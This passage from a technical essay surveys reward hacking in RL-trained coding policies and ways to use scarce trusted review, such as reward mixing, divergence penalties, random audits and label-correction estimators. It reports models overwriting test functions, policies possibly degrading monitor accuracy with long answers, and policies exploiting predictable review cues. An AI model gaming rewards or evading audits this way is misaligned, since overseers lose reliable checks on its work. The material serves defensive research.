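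The figure of 200 questions also depends on having an answer key. Calibration could use up to 200 answers per question, or 40,000 true scores, all produced from one reference answer per question. A patch has no single correct text to compare with, so the company's engineers would have to review each one. If they reviewed eight patches for each of 200 bugs, at half an hour per patch, the 1,600 reviews would take 800 hours.

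### How the alternatives compare with mixing

| Approach | Trusted data needed | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing rewards | Over 16.7% of patches in the running example, or fewer with extra weight | The policy still produces honest successes to reward | The exploit still earns more on average |
| Adapting a proxy-trained policy | Grows steeply with the adapter's dimension | The proxy policy groups inputs as experts do | Inputs that need different answers get the same one |
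| Repairing the reward | 722 to 12,482 preferences for two rounds of PBRR | The proxy's errors have a pattern that a correction can learn | The correction misses an unfamiliar exploit |
| Calibrating the strength | 200 questions with answer keys for Wang and colleagues | One setting suits most inputs | The setting is too strong for some inputs and too weak for others |

No experiment has compared all four methods on the same task with the same trusted budget, so the numbers in the table can't be used to rank them. The kind of error is a more useful guide. If the company's exploits mostly detect test functions, repairing the reward is probably the best use of its verdicts, because a few examples could correct the reward for every similar patch. If each exploit depends on a gap in one bug's tests, a correction has little to generalize from, and the engineers are better off reviewing more patches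 or writing better tests. Calibration suits a company that can't identify the exploits but can measure when more optimization starts to hurt.

The company may also need more than one of these. On the insulin task, policies eventually got worse when they were trained on PBRR's repaired reward for longer than the repair process had used. The repaired reward was still a proxy, so training on it also needed a stopping point.

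## Does the trusted signal keep its hold as the policy changes?

The company's engineers judge the patches that the policy is writing at the time of the review, whether the company uses their verdicts to set a mixture weight or to repair the reward. Training then makes high-scoring patches more common, including kinds that were too rare to appear in the review. The verdicts can therefore stay accurate while covering less and less of what the policy does.

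*Steering RL Training*, a blog post about a project in the MATS research training program, describes an exploit that was rare before training and common afterward. Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B overwrote or tried to overwrite the function that tested its code in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps in which overwriting the function earned full reward, it cheated 79% of the time. Someone who reviewed 20 answers from before training would have had a 1.8% chance of seeing an attempt, and someone who reviewed 1,000 would have had a 59% chance.

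Reviewing the starting policy also reveals little about when an exploit will take over. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict this timing before training begins, reports that the timing can vary substantially between training setups, even with the same starting policy.

### A correlation that breaks down

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this problem into their definition of reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions produced by a *base policy*, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues', because it depends only on whether the training lowered the true reward.

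One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is for a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary driving, but a policy optimized for speed learns to block the on-ramp, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the failure can't be predicted from the correlation in their driving.

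The same thing can happen with patches. Suppose 50% of the base policy's patches are good and pass the tests, 49% are bad and fail, and 1% are exploits that pass. Across these patches, the correlation between passing and being good is 0.98. But a policy that writes only exploits would pass every test without fixing anything.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward can't fall too far if the policy stays close to the base policy. With each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy,

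true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*. For single outputs, it is the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. If the policy writes only good patches, they are twice as likely as before and χ² is 1. If it writes only exploits, they are 100 times as likely and χ² is 99. The proxy gain is 0.98 in both cases. The formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.80 for the good patches, where the actual gain is 1, and at least −1.01 for the exploits, where the actual gain is −1.

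This suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). In the example, λ is 0.099. A policy that writes only good patches then scores 0.90 and one that writes only exploits scores 0.015, although both pass every test. But the highest-scoring policy, which also passes every test, still writes exploits about 2% of the time, the same as their share of passing patches before.

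A greater difficulty is that λ depends on r, which the company has to estimate from the engineers' verdicts. If the engineers review 20 random patches, there is an 82% chance that none is an exploit. In that case, the test results would match the engineers' verdicts on all 20, the estimate of r would be 1, and the penalty would be zero.

The usual KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become. For the policy that produces only exploits, the KL divergence is 4.6 and χ² is 99. If exploits had started at one patch in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the KL divergence would be 9.2 and χ² would be 9,999.

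For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations that the policies reach as well as their choices in each situation. In an insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes any one choice but leads to dangerous blood sugar levels. The table shows the median true reward in five tests, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on situations and choices | Trained on true reward |
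|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy always ended with a true reward well below the base policy's. The χ² penalty prevented this, but on the pandemic task it closed only about a tenth of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward on each task, and a company would need more trusted data to choose it.

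### Preparing for the worst true reward

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy for whichever of them would be worst for it. In the same units as before, this guarantees that

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

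The subtracted square is the smallest χ² that could produce that proxy gain, so the penalty applies only to movement beyond what the gain required. In the patch example, the guarantee for the policy with only good patches rises from 0.80 to 0.92. For the policy with only exploits, the guarantee is −1, which equals the true result.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the χ² penalty on the same five tasks. Both columns for each method use rewards rescaled so that the base policy scores 0.

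| Task | χ² penalty: true reward | χ² penalty: worst case | Robust method: true reward | Robust method: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | −19,600 | 12.7 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −1.0 | −5,310,000 | 1.3 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | −27.5 | 6,300 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | −1.5 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 8.3 | −1.8 | 5.4 | −0.1 |

The robust method did better in the worst case on every task, which is what it trains for, but it got a lower true reward on three of the five. Its protection against bad outcomes helped on the pandemic task, where the policy trained with the χ² penalty did worse than the base policy.

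The results also depend on the value of r that the developer assumes. When the researchers evaluated traffic-task policies at r = 0.9, the policy trained with r = 0.3 had a worst case of −22, while the one trained with r = 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330. In theory the second policy should have done better, since it was trained for that case, so the optimization must have fallen short. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when r is unknown. Whatever the value, a correlation measured on the base policy puts no limit on the true reward of outputs that the base policy never produces.

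### How far a fixed set of labels can take a policy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. The study used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preference labels, and optimized a policy against each smaller model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

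They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

In both formulas, α describes how useful the proxy is at first and β how quickly optimization spoils it. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

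More labels delayed the decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. A penalty did help in the table from Laidlaw and colleagues, but their unpenalized policies had trained well past the peak, so stopping early might have helped those too.

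The same rise and fall appears in recent models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on a fixed reward model for 200 steps. In clinical counseling, the model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 while the reward kept rising. The share of its replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

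How far a policy can safely move depends on the number of labels, but only weakly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

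where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the most that labels can support from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. That is 37% more for 500 times as many labels.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), as predicted. For the smallest reward model, growth with ln M fit almost equally well, but growth with M or √M clearly didn't. The policies selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, without reinforcement learning.

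The proof also assumes that the developer chooses which responses to compare without knowing anything about their rewards. Collecting labels in rounds breaks this assumption, because the improved policy tends to produce better responses to compare. The limit therefore applies to a single batch, and later rounds might do better.

### One large batch or several smaller ones

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. Suppose the developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), for a total of

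R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Refreshing the labels adds βd ln k. If every round stops at its own peak, four rounds give four times the gain of one round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small language model. In each round, the current policy responded to 1,000 instructions, a gold model compared the responses, and the researchers trained a new reward model. The gold score, their measure of real improvement, rose most in the early rounds and began to level off after three. Some over-optimization remained after the fourth round.

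Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first. Training each reward model only on the latest round's labels is a fairer test of freshness, because each model gets the same number of labels. In that version, the gold score collapsed to below zero in the first round once the KL divergence passed about 200, but stayed positive in the fourth.

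The starting point of each round also mattered. The best results came from restarting from the original policy and training it on the improved reward model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it couldn't recover from earlier over-optimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A company should therefore keep an older version of its policy to return to if it discovers an exploit late.

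In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared schedules for collecting labels and updating the model, at equal numbers of labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on preferences from a larger model that stood in for people. One schedule collected every label from the starting policy, another retrained after every 25,600 labels, and a third updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. The most efficient version of the third schedule needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what the first achieved with 200,000.

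Only part of this tenfold saving came from fresh labels. The best-performing version also estimated how uncertain its reward model was and used that estimate to choose which responses to compare. Earlier methods that updated continuously had collapsed after a while despite their fresh labels. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every reinforcement signal. Their forecast of a thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

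Baldo and colleagues updated the reward without new human labels. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent outputs and could propose a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. A second model then checked every output for the listed habits. With the penalties, the final counseling score was 3.80 rather than 3.37, and the final writing score was 60.5 rather than 54.8. "Okay" spread just as before until a penalty for it was added. Retraining the reward model on the listed habits didn't prevent hacking by itself, presumably because the policy could develop new ones.

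For the software company, the timing of reviews can matter more than their number. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.09% of patches and grows to 20%. Twenty reviews at the start would have a 1.8% chance of catching it, while five reviews once it reaches 20% would have a 67% chance. Five verdicts are far too few to train a new reward model, so the company should use them to detect the problem and pool them with earlier verdicts for any retraining.

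### When the policy learns to fool the trusted grader

Fresh verdicts help only if they judge the policy's current outputs correctly. The more weight training gives them, the more the policy gains from outputs that fool the reviewer. For their chatbot task, Laidlaw and colleagues left out the comparison with training on the "true" reward because that reward was itself a model, and the policy could exploit it with enough optimization.

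*Steering RL Training* tests how accurate a grader has to be. A monitor checked whether each answer cheated by overwriting the test function. One intervention penalized flagged answers by an amount equal to the reward for a correct solution. The other, *screening*, removed flagged answers from the update. Each setup had three runs.

With a perfect monitor, cheating fell to about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Screening doesn't punish cheating, so related behavior could still spread. Under screening, the policy tried increasingly often to overwrite the test function in answers that were otherwise correct.

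With less accurate monitors, penalties still prevented cheating more reliably than screening, but they did more damage to the model's coding. At the same monitor accuracy, the share of problems the model solved was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening (interval 0.3 to 4.3). Penalties teach the model to avoid good answers that the monitor wrongly flags, whereas screening only discards them.

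Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a monitor would work. When 10% of a perfect monitor's verdicts were flipped at random, one of three penalized runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only 80% of the time during training, yet with a penalty, cheating stayed at 0% in all three runs. A language model judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating and still gave some protection when used as a penalty. When the judge was used to screen answers instead, two of three runs learned to cheat.

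The failed run with the 90% monitor comes down to simple arithmetic. A wrong answer in the proper format earned 0.5, and an undetected exploit earned 3.5. The penalty of 3 brought a detected exploit down to 0.5, so exploits averaged

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which beats an honest failure. This is the same condition as the audit threshold for hard problems, with missed exploits in place of unreviewed ones. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, at the price of punishing false alarms more severely.

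Screening failed in a different way. When the monitor flagged more than half of the answers, few were left to learn from, so the exploits it missed dominated the update.

Some policies may also have learned to evade the monitor. In the runs that ended in cheating, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, while it changed little in the others. In one run, the answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was wrong more often than right. There were too few of these runs to show that the policy was exploiting the judge's weakness, but a human reviewer who gets tired reading long patches would also give a policy an incentive to write longer ones.

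A grader's accuracy can thus fall during training, which raises the share of outputs the grader has to review. The company could detect this decline by having a second engineer carefully recheck a few recent verdicts, without using the results for training. If the second engineer's findings also became rewards, training would reward the policy for fooling that engineer too.

### When the policy can tell which outputs get reviewed

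Even a perfect grader has limited influence if the policy can predict when the grader will be used. Suppose the engineers review only bugs in the payment system. Honest patches then earn more reward there and exploits earn more everywhere else, so the policy gets the most reward by writing honest patches for payment bugs and exploits for the rest. Reviewing more payment bugs wouldn't change this. The policy doesn't have to understand that anyone is reviewing its work, since ordinary training can link any visible cue to the behavior that earns more reward.

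A policy can learn to exploit the proxy even if it can only partly predict which patches will be reviewed. In the running example, the engineers have to review more than 16.7% of patches, so reviewing 20% at random would be enough. If half of all bugs are marked urgent, and the engineers review 38% of the patches for those bugs and 2% of the rest, the average is still 20%, but exploits earn more expected reward than honest fixes on every bug that isn't urgent. The lowest review rate that the policy can recognize therefore has to be above the threshold.

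The usual remedy is to make audits random and indistinguishable from ordinary episodes. The company can draw the sample after the policy has finished its patches, so that nothing in the bug report or working environment reveals which patches will be reviewed. Reviewed and unreviewed work should have the same instructions, tools and time limits. If audits take place in a special environment, the policy may learn to recognize it.

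Reviewing outputs at random conflicts to some extent with reviewing the most informative ones. If the engineers always pick short patches, for instance, the policy can gain by putting its exploits in long ones. As a compromise, they can review a random share of all outputs, large enough to meet the threshold by itself, and use the remaining reviews on the most informative outputs. This protects only against cues within training about which outputs will be reviewed. A policy that can distinguish training from real use could still behave differently after release, so the company would also have to audit some of the policy's work in real use.

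Random audits also give an unbiased estimate of how common exploits currently are, which targeted reviews don't. The estimate is rough when there are few reviews. If the engineers find no exploits in 20 random patches, they can be 95% confident only that the true share is below about 14%.

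## How far can cheap judgments stretch a few trusted ones?

Twenty random verdicts give only a rough estimate of how often a policy cheats, but the company also has an automatic grade for every patch its engineers haven't reviewed. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two by averaging many proxy scores and subtracting the proxy's bias, measured on the few items that have both a proxy score and a trusted one.

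### Correcting an average

Suppose a language model acts as a judge and passes or fails every patch, and the company wants to know what share of the patches are good. With n reviewed patches and N unreviewed ones, the estimate is

estimate = (average judge score on the N) + (average of verdict minus judge score on the n).

Suppose the judge passes 72% of 10,000 unreviewed patches. On 100 reviewed patches, it passes 74 and the engineers approve 71, so its pass rate there is 3 points too high. Subtracting 3 points from 72% gives an estimate that the engineers would approve 69% of the unreviewed patches. If the engineers choose which patches to review at random, this method is right on average however bad the judge is, because the subtraction cancels the judge's bias.

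A bad judge does make the estimate noisier, sometimes noisier than the verdicts alone. The tuned version avoids this by adjusting how much the judge counts:

tuned estimate = verdict average + λ × (judge average on the N − judge average on the n).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimate. In the example, the judge passed slightly more of the reviewed patches than of the others, which suggests that the engineers happened to get a slightly better batch than usual. With λ at 0.625, the tuned estimate lowers the engineers' 71% to 69.75%.

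When N is much larger than n, the best λ is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. The variance of the estimate is then 1 − ρ² times what the verdicts alone would give, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the verdicts. Each trusted label therefore does the work of

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels, even with unlimited proxy scores. For one label to do the work of ten, ρ would have to be about 0.95.

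Now suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of its right answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones. Youden's index is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the judge passes 72% of all answers. The covariance is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.126, so

ρ² = 0.126² / (0.21 × 0.2016) = 0.375,

where 0.21 and 0.2016 are the variances of the true scores and the judge's scores. The saving factor is 1.6, which means that 625 trusted labels do the work of 1,000. Without tuning, it would take 760. With a judge like this, the company's 20 verdicts and 980 judge scores would be worth about 32 verdicts.

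### Why the saving is often less than half

Developers most need cheap grading for their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that the saving factor is at most 2 when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. They also prove that no unbiased method that uses only the scores can beat the tuned estimator if the scores are pass or fail and the labeled items are a random sample.

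The limit comes from the right answers that the judge rejects. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. If the judge rejects 80 of the 100 wrong answers, it misses 20, so its other 80 errors are right answers that it rejected. Half of its 160 rejections are therefore mistaken. A judge exactly as accurate as the model always rejects as many right answers as wrong ones, and a less accurate judge rejects more right answers than wrong ones. For any judge that is better than guessing, ρ² can't exceed the share of its rejections that are correct. In this example, that share is one half, ρ² is 0.34, and the saving factor is 1.5.

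The judge in the earlier example is outside the theorem's range, because it is right 84% of the time and the model only 70%. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge's error rate is a fraction κ of the model's, the limit for the tuned estimator rises to 2/κ, or 3.75 in that example. The actual factor is only 1.6, and it falls as the model improves. It would be 1.3 if the model were right 90% of the time and the judge's two error rates stayed the same.

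They measured the factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using the judge's answers as the answer key. It stayed below 2 except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose between two chatbot responses in place of experts, the factor sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges.

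Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

### High agreement can hide a large bias

GPT-4 answered 84% of the MMLU questions correctly. If it judges other models' answers with the same accuracy, its scores for them can still be up to 16 points too high or too low. The bias is largest if all its errors go in the same direction. In the earlier example, the judge wrongly passes 9% of all answers and wrongly rejects 7%, so the errors nearly cancel and the bias is only 2 points.

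The bias can also vary from model to model. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and two better models, with accuracies of 85% and 90%, are right wherever the judge is. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, a model loses points only where it is right and the judge is wrong. The 85% model therefore scores 95%, and the 90% model scores 90%. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this when Llama 3 70B judged ten leading models on MMLU and ranked many of them in the wrong order.

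A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any saving either. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes everything agrees with the truth 90% of the time but provides no information. Youden's index, J, is a better guide because, when J is positive, ρ² lies between 4b(1 − b)J² and J, where b is the model's accuracy. For the judge in the earlier example, these limits are 0.30 and 0.60.

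Low agreement can be harmless if the errors are random. In another MMLU test, a judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, ranked the models almost perfectly.

### Estimating the judge's error rates

Several researchers instead model the judge's mistakes. If a judge rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and a share F of the answers are wrong, it rejects 0.1 + 0.6F of them. If it rejects 28% of a large batch, F must be 30%. This uses all the judge's scores, but an error in either rejection rate causes an error in the estimate of F.

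*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. It estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-labeled set, then makes the test stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

The extra strictness can outweigh the benefit of using the judge. Suppose the limit is 40%, and the company accepts a 5% chance of wrongly approving a model exactly at the limit. If the error rates are known and the judge scores 10,000 answers, the model passes if the judge rejects less than about 33.2% of them. This model passes easily at 28%. If the company instead estimates the error rates from 100 labeled answers, the cutoff falls to about 27.4% and the model fails. Yet if 30 of those 100 answers are wrong, as expected, the human labels alone would be enough to pass it.

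Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge has to be for their test to beat human labels alone. In their comparisons, prediction-powered methods were generally better at recognizing safe models, but the test shows how the judge errs, which helps a developer choose a better judge.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and restricts the error rates to ranges that the labeled data make plausible. For example, if the judge rejected 21 of 30 answers that people had marked wrong, the range for how often it rejects wrong answers would be roughly 60% to 78%. The restriction can introduce some bias, but it reduces the noise.

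This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. Grouping items by the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. If the error is mostly noise, a 30% reduction has the same effect as having about 1.4 times as many labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

### Correcting the reward during training

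The same correction works for training because a policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, is also an average over outputs. A developer can compute it from proxy rewards and correct it using the outputs that have trusted verdicts. If engineers review a random fraction f of all outputs, this amounts to giving each reviewed output the reward

proxy reward + (verdict − proxy reward)/f.

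With f at 2%, an exploit that passes the tests earns 1 if nobody reviews it and 1 − 50 = −49 if an engineer does. Its average reward is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 49 = 0, which is the correct reward for an exploit. The 16.7% threshold for mixing the two rewards therefore no longer applies, and any share of random reviews above zero is enough on average.

The correction makes the reward noisier. An exploit's reward has a standard deviation of 7, and the policy writes about 50 exploits for each one that an engineer catches. This kind of noise made Li and colleagues' policy solve fewer Countdown-Code puzzles. The developer also has to apply the correction after GRPO's normalization, as with any extra weight on verdicts.

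*Control variates* are a general way to reduce this kind of noise. A control variate is an easily computed quantity with a known average that is correlated with the harder-to-compute quantity being estimated. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) uses many runs in a low-compute, less accurate environment to reduce the noise in a gradient estimated from a few accurate runs. With the best weight on the less accurate runs, the gradient estimate stays unbiased, and its variance falls whenever the two kinds of runs are correlated.

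For a proxy reward, that correlation can disappear during training. In the earlier example with 50% good patches and 1% exploits, the correlation between passing and being good was 0.98, for a saving factor of about 25. If training turns failing patches into exploits until only 1% of patches fail, the factor drops to 1.01. The corrected estimate is still unbiased, but using the tests saves almost no verdicts.

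The correction can also affect outputs it isn't aimed at. In a simulation with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues used audits to push the policy away from known exploits. At first, this also made correct answers less common, but they avoided the problem with the same adjustment they used in their digit task.

A developer can also correct the reward with error rates estimated during training. Gupta and Joshi describe one such method for a grader that wrongly rejects some answers because of their format. The method sends about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second checker to estimate how often the grader is wrong. Training with this correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. They found no tests of such corrections against exploits.

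### Correcting preference labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the same correction to the DPO loss, the quantity that training minimizes. They compute the loss with cheap labels on all pairs, then subtract the average difference between the cheap-label loss and the trusted-label loss on the pairs that have both labels.

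In most of their experiments, they made the cheap labels by flipping 40% of the trusted ones at random, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In the last row of the table, a small language model supplied the cheap labels and a larger one the trusted labels. The numbers are the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, against opponents that differ between tasks.

| Task | Pooled labels | Corrected loss | All trusted labels |
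|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, labels from a small model | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

The correction closed 77% to 92% of the gap between pooled and fully trusted labels when the errors were random flips, but only 60% when they came from a model.

These results don't show that the cheap labels helped, because Xia and colleagues didn't compare the method with training on the trusted 20% alone. When estimating an average, labels with 40% random flips would help very little. If either response is equally likely to be the better one, ρ² is 0.04 and the saving factor is 1.04. This loss has no tuning, and without tuning the cheap labels would make the estimate of an average noisier than if it used the trusted labels alone.

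A related method counts the human labels a second time, which has much the same effect as setting λ to 0.5. This raised the win rate on summaries from 71.7% to 77.6%, but it also weakened the KL penalty relative to the rest of the objective.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) included the missing comparison in *DeDPO*. They trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, on 5,000 pairs of images from each of two datasets. People labeled a quarter of the pairs, and a model that can read images labeled the rest. The table shows PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like the images.

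| Generator and dataset | 1,250 human labels | With 3,750 AI labels, pooled | With 3,750 AI labels, corrected | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, FiFA | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| SD 1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

The corrected loss with 1,250 human labels performed roughly as well as 5,000 human labels. The AI labels agreed with people only about 80% of the time, which implies that they reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of about 1.6, although this result suggests a factor of four. On HPDv2, the extra human labels hardly raised the score, so matching them is weak evidence of a reduction. On FiFA with SDXL, the extra labels did help, and the corrected loss achieved nearly all of the same gain without them.

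Some of the gain may not come from the AI labels' accuracy. Pham and colleagues also used labels from an older model, CLIP, which agreed with people only about half the time. The corrected loss still gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a score of 21.90 with these labels. Labels no better than guesses carry no information about human taste, so the improvement over 21.76 must have another cause, such as the additional images or chance. With SDXL, the same labels gave 22.57, the same score as human labels alone, as the theory predicts.

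The correction's clearest advantage is that extra AI labels did no harm. With about 1,200 human labels, the pooled score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labeled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, while the corrected score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

The correction works less well if the proxy was trained on the same trusted labels. The proxy may then match those labels almost perfectly while still making mistakes elsewhere, so the measured bias shrinks toward zero. A company that trains a judge on its engineers' verdicts should therefore correct it with verdicts that were not used in training.

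These losses belong to a family of *doubly robust* methods, which combine two models and stay accurate if either one is right. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to errors in the reward model or the reference policy. In a simulation in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025), where the best possible reward was 1, policies earned 0.8 to 0.95 when only one of the two models was right. If the engineers choose patches for review at random, the company already knows each patch's chance of review, which is one of the things it needs.

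### Where the limit doesn't apply

A proxy can save much more than half of the trusted labels if checking an answer is easier than producing one. If a judge is right on 98% of both good and bad answers from a model that is right 70% of the time, it cuts the number of trusted labels needed by a factor of about 11. A good test suite may be this accurate, at least until the policy learns to exploit it.

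The limit also assumes that the labeled items are a random sample. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues chose which items people should label to measure how well a judge agreed with their labels. Their best methods made this measurement up to 41% more precise than random sampling. Dorner and colleagues also divided MMLU into its 57 subjects, but when GPT-4 judged stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject.

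More fundamentally, the theorem concerns how precisely a proxy helps to measure a score, but an inaccurate reward can sometimes be better for learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate rewards can trap a policy in mediocre behavior. Suppose 60% of patches are useless and worth 0, 39% are half-fixes worth 0.5, and 1% are full fixes worth 1, so the average reward is 0.205. In the paper's simplest setting, the push toward each kind of patch is its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.115 for half-fixes and 0.008 for full fixes. The probability of half-fixes therefore rises much faster at first.

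A proxy that wrongly scores half-fixes as 0 would push training only toward full fixes. Correcting the reward would remove this benefit, since the correction cancels helpful errors along with harmful ones.

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on an output have little effect on training if that output is rare enough at the start. The maximum starting probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so a rare exploit may be harmless in a short run but become common in a longer one.

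## How should an oversight budget be divided?

When a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, its cheap judgments can at most double the value of each trusted judgment, but they may cost a hundredth as much as trusted ones. How much of each a company should buy depends on the size of its oversight budget.

### Three regimes

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured how the best mix of good and weak labels changes with the budget. They priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, where $1 stands for whatever a good label actually costs. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied the weak labels. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on good labels for other examples.

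The table shows the best mixture at each budget. The numbers of labels assume that the whole budget goes on labels.

| Budget | Weak share of labels | Weak labels | Good labels | Spending on good labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
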